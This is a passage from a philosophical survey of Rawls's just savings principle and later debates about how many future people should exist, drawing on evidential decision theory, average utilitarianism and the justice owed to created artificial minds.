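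The amount of saving depends on how strong the priority is. The third plan in the earlier table, heavy saving, gave the generations 6, 18 and 30. A mild form of priority ranks plans by the product of the three figures, and heavy saving has the highest product, at 3,240, compared with 2,106 for modest saving and 1,000 for no saving. A stronger form ranks plans by the sum of the reciprocals, with the lowest sum best. Modest saving then comes first, at 0.244, compared with 0.256 for heavy saving and 0.300 for no saving. Neither form gives a reason to stop saving once institutions are secure, because a benefit to a rich generation still counts for something. Picchio reports that Wall, too, thinks the parties would choose a principle much like positive savings.

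Attas, by contrast, makes just saving a clause in the full statement of the difference principle. He agrees that real generations cannot cooperate for mutual benefit, but he thinks the original position can represent them as if they could. According to Picchio, Attas keeps Rawls's two stages and allows further saving after the second has begun, provided it benefits the least advantaged. A railway programme might qualify if it raised the wages of the poorest workers now and left later generations richer.

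Gaspart and Gosseries are stricter. They justify the accumulation phase and the steady state on separate grounds, and Picchio reports their conclusion that in the steady state both saving and dissaving are unjust, with some exceptions. A maximin rule could lead to this conclusion. Suppose the worst off have 30 in each of two generations if the first does exactly the necessary upkeep. If it saves more, they have 28 and then 33. If it runs down its capital, they have 32 and then 26. The lowest figures are 30, 28 and 26, so maximin requires the first generation to pass on exactly what it received. Extra saving would leave the poorest people in the first generation with 28 in order to help people who would have had 30 without it.

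This is a serious point against governments that squeeze the poor for the sake of growth. But it goes further than Rawls, who lets citizens save more than justice requires. On Picchio's reading, the later form of the difference principle requires only that existing inequalities benefit the worst off, not that a society make them as rich as possible. A just society could then decide to consume less and build a great library for its grandchildren, as long as its poorest members did not pay for it. Gosseries (2019), in *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?*, later argued that it can be unjust to some degree that we are richer than a dead generation that saved for us, even if no one acted unjustly. This view fits Rawls less well, since he holds that the one-way flow of benefits is in itself neither just nor unjust.

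Brandstedt has since combined elements of both approaches. In his chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics*, he reads just saving as a priority principle while a society is building its institutions and a difference principle once it only has to maintain them. This explains why a poor generation should save for richer ones at first and why the duty changes later. But someone still has to judge when the institutions are complete, and Brandstedt questions whether the principle leads to a steady-state economy.

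### A sense of justice, and things that last

Other philosophers have looked for a better reason to save than self-interest under full compliance. Roger Paden, in *Rawls’s Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice* (1997), appeals to the sense of justice that people in the original position would have. He regards later generations as outsiders whom the living should treat so that they can become members of a just society. He places this duty in what Rawls calls nonideal theory, which deals with injustice and unfavourable conditions.

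Paden's account has a clear advantage over the others because it gives saving a natural end. If the aim is to bring later people into a just society, the living have done enough when they pass on working institutions and the means to keep them going, and they do not have to make anyone richer than that. The account is less convincing about what the parties would choose. For Rawls, their sense of justice ensures that they will keep to whatever they agree, but they cannot use it to decide what to agree on, since they have not yet chosen the principles of justice. Calling later people outsiders is also odd in a theory in which society is cooperation from one generation to the next.

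Brandstedt (2016) would change the list of primary goods instead of the parties' motives. He adds a sixth item, the "sustainability of values", meaning assurance that what people value can continue over time. He takes the idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked how we would live if we knew the world would end soon after our own deaths. Scheffler conjectured that people would lose confidence in many of their activities. Few would see much point in cancer research or building a railway, and taking part in a tradition might also lose its meaning. If many of our values depend in this way on people who will live after us, parties who don't know their own values have reason to protect the future.

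This resembles Partridge's idea that people have a psychological need to care about things that will outlast them, but Brandstedt relies instead on what it is to value something, which usually includes seeing a reason to preserve it. He admits that not everyone values things this way. A hedonist might care only about present pleasure and lose nothing if the world ended after him. But the parties do not know whether they are hedonists, just as they do not know whether they are religious when they protect liberty of conscience.

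Brandstedt also answers the suggestion that the problem disappears because generations overlap. Joseph Heath argued in 2013 that people can have a selfish reason to support those who will never repay them. In a pension scheme that pays the old out of the wages of the young, each worker contributes because she expects later workers to do the same for her. Brandstedt accepts this for schemes that already exist. But no such scheme pays people to cut greenhouse gas emissions, so most of those who would bear the burden now can expect no comparable return.

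On his account, refusing to save is unfair to people now alive because it treats them "like mayflies", as if they had no concerns beyond their own lives. He accepts that the resulting duty is about future people but not owed to them. His account therefore faces the same difficulty as Hubin's theory, and unlike Rawls's rule, it doesn't support complaints against earlier generations. Protecting the new primary good can also require more or less than preserving institutions that are just. A monastic order might need its land and library for centuries, which could require more saving than Rawls's duty does, but its traditions might survive well under a dictator.

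### Where the duty should end

Rawls wanted the duty to save to end once just institutions are secure, but the revised rule alone cannot make it end there. It tells the parties to choose the savings schedule they would want everyone to have followed, and parties who prefer more primary goods to less will see that later generations could have more than 5. Picchio is right about this, but he is less persuasive when he says that generations in the steady state are free riders because they receive a great deal and contribute little. They pass on as much as they received, and in the model with the cube root of capital, maintaining that capital alone took a third of their income.

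The best argument for ending the duty to save at some point comes from liberty. In a passage Picchio quotes, Rawls says that a society's wealth depends on how its people decide to live, and that the priority of liberty means "we cannot be forced to engage in work that is highly productive". The parties do not know whether they will want to work long hours or to spend more time in prayer, study or looking after their parents. If the duty ends once institutions are secure, each later generation can decide for itself whether to pursue growth, which a permanent duty would not allow. A party who already has secure liberties and enough to live on has good reason to keep that choice open, even at the risk of inheriting less. Picchio can reply that the required growth might be so slow that it hardly restricts anyone. But even slow growth adds up over many generations, so the argument from liberty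 makes ending the duty reasonable without proving that every self-interested party would choose to end it.

The strongest version of the modest duty therefore uses English's argument and Rawls's revised rule to divide the burden between generations. It takes its goal from the principles for institutions that the parties have already chosen. Paden's account describes that goal well even if his argument for it fails. Once a society reaches that goal, Attas's condition seems better than a ban on further saving, since it lets people build for the future while protecting the poor from the burden. Brandstedt's primary good gives the living another reason to maintain what they have inherited, but the duty should not depend on it, because later people would then have no claim of their own.

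This version still depends on what it takes to keep institutions secure. That takes more resources when the population grows, and it may also require growing wealth. Picchio cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, who argues that liberal values and democratic institutions have flourished in periods of economic growth and that stagnation has coincided with declining trust and openness. Picchio doubts that this is well enough established to count among the general facts the parties know. If Friedman is right, a society that stopped growing could slowly lose the institutions it had saved to build, and Rawls's own principle would require it to keep saving.

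## 2020 to 2025: choosing how many will exist

Under Rawls's revised rule, the parties have a reason to save because they would want earlier generations to have saved for them. They lose that reason if they can also decide that nobody will come after them. Mogensen discussed this problem in a talk in June 2020 and credits it to Johan Gustafsson. The two published a joint solution in December 2025.

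### How the parties can tell that they come first

In Gustafsson and Mogensen's Case One, the first generation can either save and bring a second, much richer generation into existence, or consume everything and leave no descendants. The figures below come from their Case Two, which adds chance.

| Choice | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Save and have descendants | 1 | 13 |
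| Consume everything | 5 | Never exists |

The parties know that the first generation faces or once faced this choice, but the veil of ignorance should hide whether they belong to it. A party who thought she was equally likely to be in either generation would agree to save, because saving gives an average of 7, compared with 5 for not saving.

But she can also work out which generation she belongs to. The second generation and any later ones will exist only if the parties choose a principle that requires saving. Her own existence cannot depend on her choice, because she has to exist to choose. So she must belong to the first generation, where she has 5 if her generation consumes everything and 1 if it saves. Every party reasons in the same way, so they agree to save nothing and have no children.

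Mogensen points out that the parties could adopt a general principle that every generation must save nothing and leave no descendants. Rawls's ban on principles that name particular people does not exclude it. His revised rule does not stop the first generation from choosing it either, because that generation has no predecessors whose saving it could want.

A Rawlsian might answer that if the parties can learn who they are from the option, we should take it off the list. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the veil should hide only what distinguishes the parties from other people. If the parties leave no descendants, they are the only people who ever live, so they have not favoured themselves over anyone. This reply is not conclusive, because the parties work out their position while a second generation is still possible and use that knowledge to choose the one option under which nobody from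 that generation can complain. A Rawlsian could insist that the veil has to work for every option the parties consider, not only the one they choose. But she would still have to explain how they can consider whether a second generation should exist without realising that they come before it.

A society's institutions and savings predictably affect the size of the next generation, so a theory of justice would leave out part of what it should cover if it stipulated that the parties do not decide who exists. The problem remains even if Attas is right to doubt that there ever was a first generation, because there could have been one, and the people who decide whether to make the first artificial minds would be in much the same position.

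Trustees can make the same inference about the people they represent, as long as each trustee can represent only someone who exists and that her choice does not affect whom she represents. Mogensen compares trustees to guardian angels and adds that they would be a poor model of free citizens.

### Newcomb's problem

The parties' inference depends on what Gustafsson and Mogensen call the Causal View. According to this view, the parties think their agreement causes certain principles to govern their society. To understand the alternative, we need a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

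In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, you can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

| Your choice | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
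|---|---|---|
| Only the closed box | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever she predicted, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But if her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

Evidential decision theory recommends the option you would most like to learn that you will choose, which here means one box. Causal decision theory recommends the option that you can expect to cause the best outcome, which means two. Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. If *k* stands for a way the world might be that you cannot affect, and *u* for the value of the outcome, then the value of an act *a* is

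evidential: the sum over every *k* of P(*k* given *a*) × *u*(*k* and *a*)

causal: the sum over every *k* of P(*k*) × *u*(*k* and *a*)

The evidential formula uses the probability that the million is there given that you take one box, or given that you take two. The causal formula uses the same probability for both acts, because your choice cannot change what is already in the box.

The theories usually agree. For example, both reject the earlier argument for taking up smoking, because smoking makes lung cancer more likely. They disagree only when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

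In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think exactly alike, if one cooperates, she has strong evidence that the other will too, but she does not cause him to. She should cooperate according to evidential decision theory, but not according to causal decision theory. Rawls's parties are in a similar position, because the veil of ignorance removes anything that could make them reason differently. Under full compliance, their ancestors are like a second player who thinks as they do and has already chosen.

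### Choosing by the news

Gustafsson and Mogensen replace the Causal View with the Evidential View, on which the parties treat their agreement as evidence of which principles govern society rather than as a cause of those principles governing it. They also assume that the parties follow evidential decision theory. Both assumptions are necessary, because parties who thought their choice had no effects, and cared only about its effects, would be indifferent between principles.

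In Case One, a party thinks nothing depends causally on her choice, so she can no longer argue that the second generation's existence does. She might try to reach the same conclusion from evidence instead: "My choice is evidence of whether the second generation exists, but not of whether I exist, since I already know that I do. So I am not in the second generation."

This argument is invalid. Someone who knows who his father is, but not who the masked man is, cannot conclude that the masked man is not his father, because he may not recognise his father in a mask. Similarly, a party can be certain that she exists but unsure whether the second generation does, even if she in fact belongs to it.

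So she compares what she would learn from each choice. If she chooses to consume everything, she learns that only the first generation exists and that she has 5. If she chooses to save, she learns that there are two generations, but not which one is hers. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either, she expects 7, so saving is better news.

The same reasoning explains why parties who know they all belong to one generation should save. In the earlier example, each generation after the first has 90 if all save and 60 if none does. Under full compliance, parties who choose a rule of saving learn that their ancestors saved too. Rawls was right that the parties cannot affect what earlier generations did, but this is decisive only if they care solely about the effects of their choice. Gustafsson and Mogensen suggest that English may have had evidential reasoning in mind when she based her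 argument on full compliance.

This also deals with the woman who is glad to be alive and so wants her ancestors to have saved exactly as they did. Her existence is certain whichever principle she chooses, so no choice can be good or bad news about it. An assembly of everyone who will ever live also becomes possible, because its choice cannot remove any of its members. They can only learn from it how many people there are and how they live. Rawls can therefore do without the present time of entry interpretation, and created minds could take part in the agreement with their makers.

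### Whether the parties may reason in this way

Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one. Defenders of one-boxing say one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational.

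Most specialists reject the theory behind one-boxing, but the main objection to one-boxing does not apply to Rawls's parties under the Evidential View. Someone who takes one box gives up $1,000 that she could have had. A party behind the veil thinks that none of her choices has any effect, so she gives up nothing by choosing one principle over another. Under causal theory, all the principles are equally good choices for her. Someone who would take both boxes could therefore still let the parties break the tie by considering what each choice is evidence of.

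Mogensen argues that Rawls already needed the parties to think that their choice has no effects. Rawls's principles regulate the starting positions into which people are born, and no agreement among adults can give those adults a better start. So the parties are either souls waiting to be born, as the psychologist Steven Pinker once described them, or ordinary people whose choice can only be evidence about the start they had. The second picture fits much better with Rawls's view that anyone can enter the original position at any time.

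Mogensen also argues that Rawls needs evidential decision theory to explain why the parties can ignore the risk of disagreement. Suppose two parties each get 10 if both choose principle P, 8 if both choose Q and nothing if they choose differently. If each follows evidential decision theory and is certain that the other will choose as she does, both choose P. A causal theorist needs an estimate of what the other will choose that does not depend on her own choice. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will choose Q, then P has an expected value of 3 and Q of 5.6, so she would choose Q even though both prefer P.

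This argument is weaker than the one about starting positions, because two people who can talk before they vote could agree on P. Mogensen also accepts that a causal theorist could ignore disagreement if she thought the other party equally likely to choose either principle, but he doubts that she could justify this assumption.

A Rawlsian who dislikes evidential decision theory might instead have the parties compare complete histories and ask which they would rather belong to. In Case One this again means comparing 5 with 7. This is much the same proposal, though, because the parties must still suppose that they belong to whichever history they choose, and the Evidential View explains why they may suppose this.

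### A generation that may never exist

In Case One, saving guarantees that there will be a second generation. In Case Two, the first generation has 5 if it does not save and 1 if it does. If it saves, a fair coin toss determines whether a second generation of the same size will exist and have 13. To decide whether to save, a party must know how likely she is to belong to a generation that may never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider three ways of assigning the probabilities.

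| Method | What the party considers equally likely | Value of saving |
|---|---|---|
| By generation | Belonging to the first or the second generation | 7 |
| By position | Being in the first generation with successors, in the first without them, or in the second | 5 |
| By outcome | Each result of the coin toss, and then each generation that exists under that result | 4 |

If she reasons by generation, the first has 1 however the coin lands and the second has 13 if it exists, which gives an average of 7. If she reasons by position, the three positions are worth 1, 1 and 13, which gives an average of 5. If she reasons by outcome, she expects 7 if the coin produces a second generation and 1 if it does not, which gives an average of 4. Not saving is worth 5, so saving is better by the first method, equal by the second and worse by the third.

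The methods based on positions and on outcomes correspond to two answers to a probability puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers flip a fair coin to decide whether to wake a woman once or twice, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should still think the chance of the two-waking result is one half. Others say two thirds, because two of the three possible wakings follow that result.

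Similarly, a party who reasons by position thinks there is a two-thirds chance of a second generation, although the coin is fair. Gustafsson and Mogensen mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that this kind of reasoning would let someone become almost certain, without looking at the world, that a theory on which vastly more people exist is true.

Reasoning by generation also gives strange results when a generation is unlikely to exist. If the chance of a second generation falls from one half to one in a million, saving is still worth 7, because the party asks only what each generation would have if it existed. By either of the other methods, saving is now worth almost exactly 1. Someone who reasoned by generation would have to care as much about extremely unlikely people as about those now alive. She would also see no improvement in making a terrible life less likely unless she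 could rule it out completely.

But the parties are self-interested, so they will not reject a method because it seems morally strange. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore look for cases in which a method leads the parties to harm their own interests, and find them in sequences of choices. In their Case Three, the first generation can stop or go ahead, and a certain event then has an even chance of happening. If the first generation has gone ahead and the event happens, it must decide whether to create a second generation.

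| Plan | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | First generation has 2 | First generation has 10 |
| Go ahead, and do not create | First generation has 3 | First generation has 11 |
| Go ahead, and create if the event happens | First generation has 7, second has 1 | First generation has 11 |

Suppose the parties reason by generation. They know that if they go ahead and the event happens, they will create the second generation, because the two generations would then average 4 (7 and 1), which is better than the 3 the first would have alone. So they expect going ahead to give the first generation 9 (the average of 7 and 11) and the second 1, for an overall average of 5. Stopping gives them an average of 6, so they stop and end up with 2 or 10. If they had gone ahead without creating anyone, the same people would have had 3 or 11, so stopping leaves them worse off by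 1 whether or not the event happens.

Reasoning by position leads to a similar trap in another example. Stopping gives the first generation 1 or 17. Going ahead gives it 18 if the event does not happen. If the event does happen, the parties can choose one generation with 2 or two generations with 2 and 4, and they would choose two because an average of 3 is better than 2. The three possible positions after going ahead are then worth 2, 4 and 18, an average of 8. Stopping is worth an average of 9, so they stop, although they could have had 2 or 18 by going ahead and creating nobody. Gustafsson (2019), in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, calls such cases value pumps.

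Parties who reason by outcome avoid both traps. In Case Three they value going ahead at 7.5, the average of 4 and 11, so they do not stop. They value a plan before the event at the average of its values afterwards, so improving a later choice always improves the whole plan.

Reasoning by outcome leads to ex post average utilitarianism, which Gustafsson and Mogensen think the parties would choose. For each possible history, the parties work out the average well-being of everyone who lives in it, multiply that average by the history's probability, and add up the results. In Case Two they refuse to save, because the total is 4 if they save and 5 if they don't. They would save if the chance of a second generation were above two thirds.

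The value pumps rule out two methods, but they do not prove that the parties must care about the average. A principle that maximised expected total well-being would also avoid the pumps. The parties choose the average because they are certain that they exist, so a larger population does not improve their chances of getting a life. Parfit's objection that this certainty makes the parties partial applies here too. Gustafsson and Mogensen could reply that everyone who will ever live exists, so the certainty does not favour some people over others. That reply seems enough if justice concerns only people who live at some time, but anyone who thinks we should also be impartial towards people who might have lived will not accept it.

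### When the average goes against everyone affected

The parties may also choose a principle they would later regret. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, compare two options when a fair coin determines which of two states of the world holds.

| | Option A, heads | Option A, tails | Option B, heads | Option B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
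| Ann | 1 | Never exists | 1 | Never exists |
| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The choice does not affect Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under A and of 1 or 9 under B, so B is better for him. But the expected average is 4 under A and only 3 under B, because Bob gets 9 only when Ann also exists, and her lower figure brings down the average. The principle therefore selects A, which is worse for Bob, the only person the choice affects.

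Gustafsson and Mogensen discuss a similar case in which one option gives each generation a higher expected well-being if it exists, but the average principle selects the other. They answer that the parties are more likely to belong to the better-off generation under the option they choose. This answer does not work for Ann and Bob, whose chances of existing are the same under both options. The parties could instead say that being Bob would be evidence for tails, since under heads they might have been Ann. By their method, a party who turns out to be Bob should think there is a two-thirds chance of tails, which makes A better for her. But Bob knows that he would have existed either way, so he has no reason to think tails is more likely. It is hard to see why he should accept a principle based on odds he would reject once he learned who he was.

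*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) starts from a similar principle, that a prospect is better if it is better for someone who is sure to exist and worse for nobody. As the title indicates, this leads to maximising expected total well-being rather than average well-being.

One of the older objections is that maximizing average well-being can favor adding a person in misery over adding many people with decent lives. Suppose 100 people have 10 each. Adding one person whose life is so bad that it counts as −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. Gustafsson and Spears suggest that a defender of the average could deny that any level of well-being is negative, since a negative level is supposed to be worse than not existing and the theory doesn't compare lives with nonexistence. This reply doesn't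 remove the problem, because lives of almost uninterrupted pain would still be possible, and people who can make new minds might make some that live this way.

Gustafsson and Mogensen say that such objections appeal to moral intuitions, which self-interested parties do not consult. But they admit that the objections might count against this whole way of thinking about justice. On Rawls's method the objections would have to count against it, since he adjusts the original position and our convictions until they fit each other.

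### Expected utility or maximin

The argument for the average also depends on assuming that the parties maximise expected utility. Rawls refused to apply maximin to saving, but he did not say what should replace it. Gustafsson and Mogensen assume expected utility theory without arguing for it at length, and it matters as much as the Evidential View. In Case One, the worst outcome is 1 if the parties save and 5 if they do not. So if they follow maximin, they will still choose to leave no descendants, even though the Evidential View means they are no longer certain that they come first.

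Gustafsson and Mogensen show how the parties could combine evidential reasoning with a more moderate rule. A party who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities might consider every set her evidence allows and choose the option that does best under the set least favourable to it. In Case One, if *q* is the chance of belonging to the first generation, saving is worth 13 − 12*q*, which is more than 5 only if *q* is below two thirds. So a party who cannot rule out a 70 per cent chance of being first will refuse to save, and one who can rule out anything above 60 per cent will agree to.

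Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives reasons to distrust maximin. Suppose one arrangement gives Alice and Bob a 99 per cent chance of getting 101 each and a 1 per cent chance of getting 1 each, while another gives them 2 and 3 for certain. Under maximin, we compare only the worst possible outcomes, so we must choose the second arrangement, although it is less equal and both of them can expect far less from it. Rawls would avoid this result because he applies the difference principle to what people can expect.

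But this can also go wrong when people choose more than once. Alice and Bob can have 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each expects 5 from the toss. Once the coin has landed, the difference principle requires them to switch to an arrangement that gives both of them 3, if one is available. If they foresee this, they take 4 each and give up the gamble that both preferred.

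These cases are a serious problem for the difference principle, but they do not show that the parties should maximise the average. Gustafsson reads Rawls as allowing the parties to use probabilities with an objective basis, such as a coin toss. Rawls objects only when someone who does not know who she is assumes she is equally likely to be anyone. The average principle needs both kinds of probability. In Case Two, Rawls could accept the even chance that the coin produces a second generation, but not the assumption that a party is then equally likely to belong to either generation. He could therefore accept that maximin is the wrong rule for known risks and still refuse to gamble on his own identity, especially if the worst position would be hardly bearable.

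### A hundred people and nine hundred minds

The choice between the average and maximin matters greatly when people decide whether to create new minds. In our own example, a society of 100 people, each with a well-being of 10, considers creating 900 minds. We assume that the minds can be parties to the agreement and that one scale measures everyone's well-being.

| Plan | Each person | Each mind | Average | Lowest level |
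|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Create minds at 8 | 30 | 8 | 10.2 | 8 |
| Create minds at 7 | 30 | 7 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Create minds at 40 | 2 | 40 | 36.2 | 2 |

We compare each plan separately with creating nobody. Parties who maximise the average refuse to create minds at 7 but agree at 8. They also agree at 40, even though the existing people lose most of what they have. A party who does not know who she is thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she is one of the minds. If she follows maximin, she refuses every time, because someone always ends up below 10. Parties who maximise the total agree every time, since even creating minds at 7 raises it from 1,000 to 9,300.

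The average principle is too lenient on makers who set the levels themselves. When the people have 30, the minds need just under 7.8 each to keep the average at 10. If the people can raise themselves to 92, the minds need only 1 each and the average is still 10.1. The richer the makers become, the worse the principle lets them treat the minds, because the makers' own gains raise the average as much as anyone else's. Dividing the first plan's total equally would give everyone 10.2 but leave the average unchanged, so parties who care only about the average have no reason to prefer the equal division.

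With an equal division, maximin would allow the minds too, because nobody would have less than 10. Maximin therefore allows creation as long as nobody, whether person or mind, has less than the worst-off person would have had without the new minds. This protects the minds from makers who want to exploit them to enrich themselves, but it is also very strict. It would forbid creating 900 minds with 9.9 each, even if every person rose to 1,000 and the minds had excellent lives.

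The plan with minds at 40 raises the opposite worry. Rawls wants the parties to make only agreements they could keep in good faith, and people who had 10 might find it impossible to accept 2 for the sake of beings who need never have existed. His savings principle also limits what later generations can demand of earlier ones, however much the later ones would gain. If 2 is too little for a decent life, Rawls has good reason to reject the plan, even though nine tenths of the population would flourish. It is less obvious that the people should be able to refuse if 2 still allows them a comfortable life.

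People who have already died can also change the result, because the average covers everyone who ever lives. Suppose 1,000 people had already lived and died with 2 each. The overall average is then about 2.7 without the minds and about 5.7 with minds at 7. The parties would now accept the plan they rejected before, only because their ancestors were poor. Critics call this the Egyptology objection, after the idea that whether to have a child might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

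One way to avoid the literal version is to average within each generation and add the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this still makes the value of a new life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant to it.

If the makers can set every level, they can compare all the plans with one another instead of comparing each one separately with creating nobody. Parties who maximise the average would then choose minds at 40 over minds at 8, and minds at 50 over minds at 40 if the people's share stayed the same. The makers might reach 50 by giving the minds better lives, but if they control what the minds want, they could also reach it by making the minds easier to satisfy.

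## 1971 to 2025: choosing what the new beings will be like

In section 17 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls briefly considers improving later people's abilities. He writes that "the parties want to insure for their descendants the best genetic endowment", and that they take their own as fixed. He never wrote about makers who decide what later beings will want.

Rawls makes the remark at the end of his discussion of talent. In his view, nobody deserves to be born clever or strong, and the difference principle lets talented people profit from their gifts only in ways that also help the worst off. He has so far treated the distribution of talents as a fact of nature, but he now admits that society affects it. For example, a caste system tends to split people into separate biological populations, and a government could adopt eugenic policies, which try to influence the traits people inherit. Rawls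 thinks the less fortunate would not generally gain by holding the talented back, because under the difference principle other people's abilities work to their advantage. Each person also has an interest in having greater abilities herself, since they help her follow the plan of life she prefers.

Rawls treats the choice of inherited traits as a question between generations, like saving. He thinks earlier generations owe later ones reasonable policies on these traits. At the least, a society should keep up the general level of natural abilities and prevent "the diffusion of serious defects". He calls the matter speculative and difficult, and gives it one paragraph. He ends by conjecturing that if ability has an upper limit, a society might eventually reach it, and its members would then have the greatest equal talent as well as the greatest equal liberty.

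This argument relies on the family ties that Rawls later dropped from his theory, since the parties agree to these measures "for the sake of their successors". His revised savings rule could replace those ties, because each party would want earlier generations to have looked after the abilities she was born with. But under that rule the parties would also weigh the sacrifices involved, so they would not pursue the best possible endowment at the expense of everything else, just as they would not agree to save 90 per cent of their income.

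### Treatment, enhancement and general-purpose abilities

By the end of the century, genetic intervention looked much less remote. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler ask what justice requires once society can influence genes that used to be a matter of luck. Their main argument appeals to equality of opportunity. Serious disease restricts what people can do with their lives, so if justice requires treating it, justice can also require using genetic measures to prevent it. In their view, justice less often requires enhancement, which improves people beyond normal functioning. But they do not think the line between treatment and enhancement determines what is permissible.

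They also consider what parents may choose for their children, and give special weight to general-purpose means, which are useful in nearly any plan of life. A child with a good memory, for example, can use it for law, music or running a shop, whereas a body built for a single sport suits only a few plans. Parents who design a child around their own ideal may infringe what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future. General-purpose means correspond to Rawls's primary goods, and they make it possible to define "best" without relying on anyone's idea of a perfect human being.

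The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas attacked this kind of liberal eugenics in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He accepts genetic intervention against serious illness because we can presume that the future person would agree to it, but he does not think we can presume agreement to enhancement. Even a good memory may harm someone who needs to forget. Parents who choose their child's traits also become co-authors of her life, and she can neither reverse their choice nor do the same to them.

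The point about memory has some force. Rawls can say that people who have more money than they want may give it away, but nobody can give back an inborn trait. Still, a trait does not have to help everyone to be worth providing, and most people would rather remember too much than too little. The worry about co-authorship is more serious, and it applies to aims more than to abilities. If parents choose a good memory for their daughter because they want a chess champion, she can still become a historian. If they could also give her an overriding love of chess, she would be able to study history but would never want to.

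### Minds A and B

People who make artificial minds might be able to choose those minds' aims precisely, which nobody can yet do with a child. Rawls measures shares by primary goods because people need them whatever their aims. A government has to accept the aims its citizens already have, but a maker could choose aims that take few resources to satisfy, and then claim to owe the mind correspondingly little.

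In an invented example, two possible minds are equally intelligent. Mind A has broad aims. It wants to study, make friends and choose its own work, and it needs 10 units of income, liberty and opportunity to do so. Mind B wants only to serve its maker. It enjoys serving and needs 2 units for electricity and repairs.

| Way of judging | A with 10 units | B with 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Has everything it wants | Has everything it wants |
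| Primary goods | Has a full share | Has 8 less than a full share |
| Non-identity argument | No complaint | No complaint, because it would otherwise not exist |

If satisfaction is what matters, A and B are equally well off when each has what it wants, but A needs 10 units of resources and B needs only 2. A maker who has 10 units can satisfy one A or five Bs. With 6 units, he would leave A short of much of what it wants, while B would have 4 to spare. A maker who tries to do well by his minds on this measure will therefore keep choosing minds that want less.

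Whether primary goods avoid this result depends on why they count as primary. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls admits that in 1971 he left unclear whether they depend only on the facts of human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. If they depend only on psychology, a maker who changes the psychology changes the primary goods, so 2 units may be all that B needs. Rawls decided that they also depend on the moral ideal. In his view, people have the two moral powers and a higher-order interest in developing and using them, and primary goods meet their "needs as citizens as opposed to their preferences and desires". If B has those powers (a separate question for any real artificial system), it needs as much as A, and 2 units leave it 8 short.

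This is a good reason to prefer primary goods to satisfaction, but a maker could still get round a measure based on primary goods in two ways. He could give B all 10 units and wait for B to hand 8 of them back, since B wants nothing except to serve him. Rawls would let a hermit give away his income too, but the people who receive the hermit's money did not design him to be generous. Measuring what each mind starts with does not detect this difference. The maker could also leave out B's capacity to question its aims. B might then lack one of the moral powers, and with it the only qualification that Rawls clearly says is enough for a claim to equal justice, so the maker might owe B less because he had limited it more.

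The maker can also use the non-identity argument. If B's share looks small, he can answer that a mind with A's aims would have been A, not B, so B would never have existed. Parfit's principle Q counts against choosing B if B would be worse off than A, but B would be worse off only if we measure by primary goods. Reiman's appeal to interests that anyone would have faces the same difficulty, because someone must first decide whether B has an interest in more than 2 units.

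Biondi (2021), in *Machines and Non-Identity Problems*, argues that the problem is harder for machines than in its standard form. He asks whether we can have obligations to technologies that do not exist yet, and whether we can harm or benefit a machine by making it one way rather than another. The example suggests one reason to agree with him. Parfit's policies of Conservation and Depletion change who is born but not what people need, so we can compare their lives on a single scale. The choice between A and B also changes what the new beings need, which makes their lives harder to compare in this way.

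It is also harder to say when two machines would be the same individual. Writers on genetics usually distinguish selecting an embryo, which changes who is born, from editing one, which changes what that person is like. *(Re)producing Identities* questions this division and describes another category, interventions that both affect a person and change her identity. Changing a mind's most basic aims could easily belong in this category. If an engineer replaces B's love of serving with A's curiosity just before switching the machine on, it is unclear whether he has improved B or made A instead.

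### What creators owe

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001, revised 2005), Bostrom proposed seven principles. Under two of them, a mind's moral status does not depend on whether it runs on silicon or biological tissue, or on whether someone designed it deliberately. These two principles rule out the view, which Rawls found in Locke, that a created person must obey the creator.

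Three more principles deal with the decision to create. The interests of existing people should guide that decision, but a being that will exist tomorrow already counts, so nobody should set up a mechanism today that will harm it. It is generally unethical to create someone whose life is likely to be not worth living. Creators also have some reason to choose, among the beings they could make, the one likely to have the life most worth living, and they ought to choose it if the candidates are equally good for everyone else. The remaining principles make creators responsible for fair provision and, so far as they control what the being is like, for what it does. A competent being is also fully responsible for what it does.

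These principles rule out much cruelty, but they do not settle the choice between A and B. We cannot pick the life most worth living until we know whether B's perfect satisfaction makes up for its narrow aims. Even if A's life is better, B gives its maker free labour. The two are therefore not equally good for everyone else, and other reasons may outweigh the reason to choose A. "Fair provisions" could also mean 2 units or 10.

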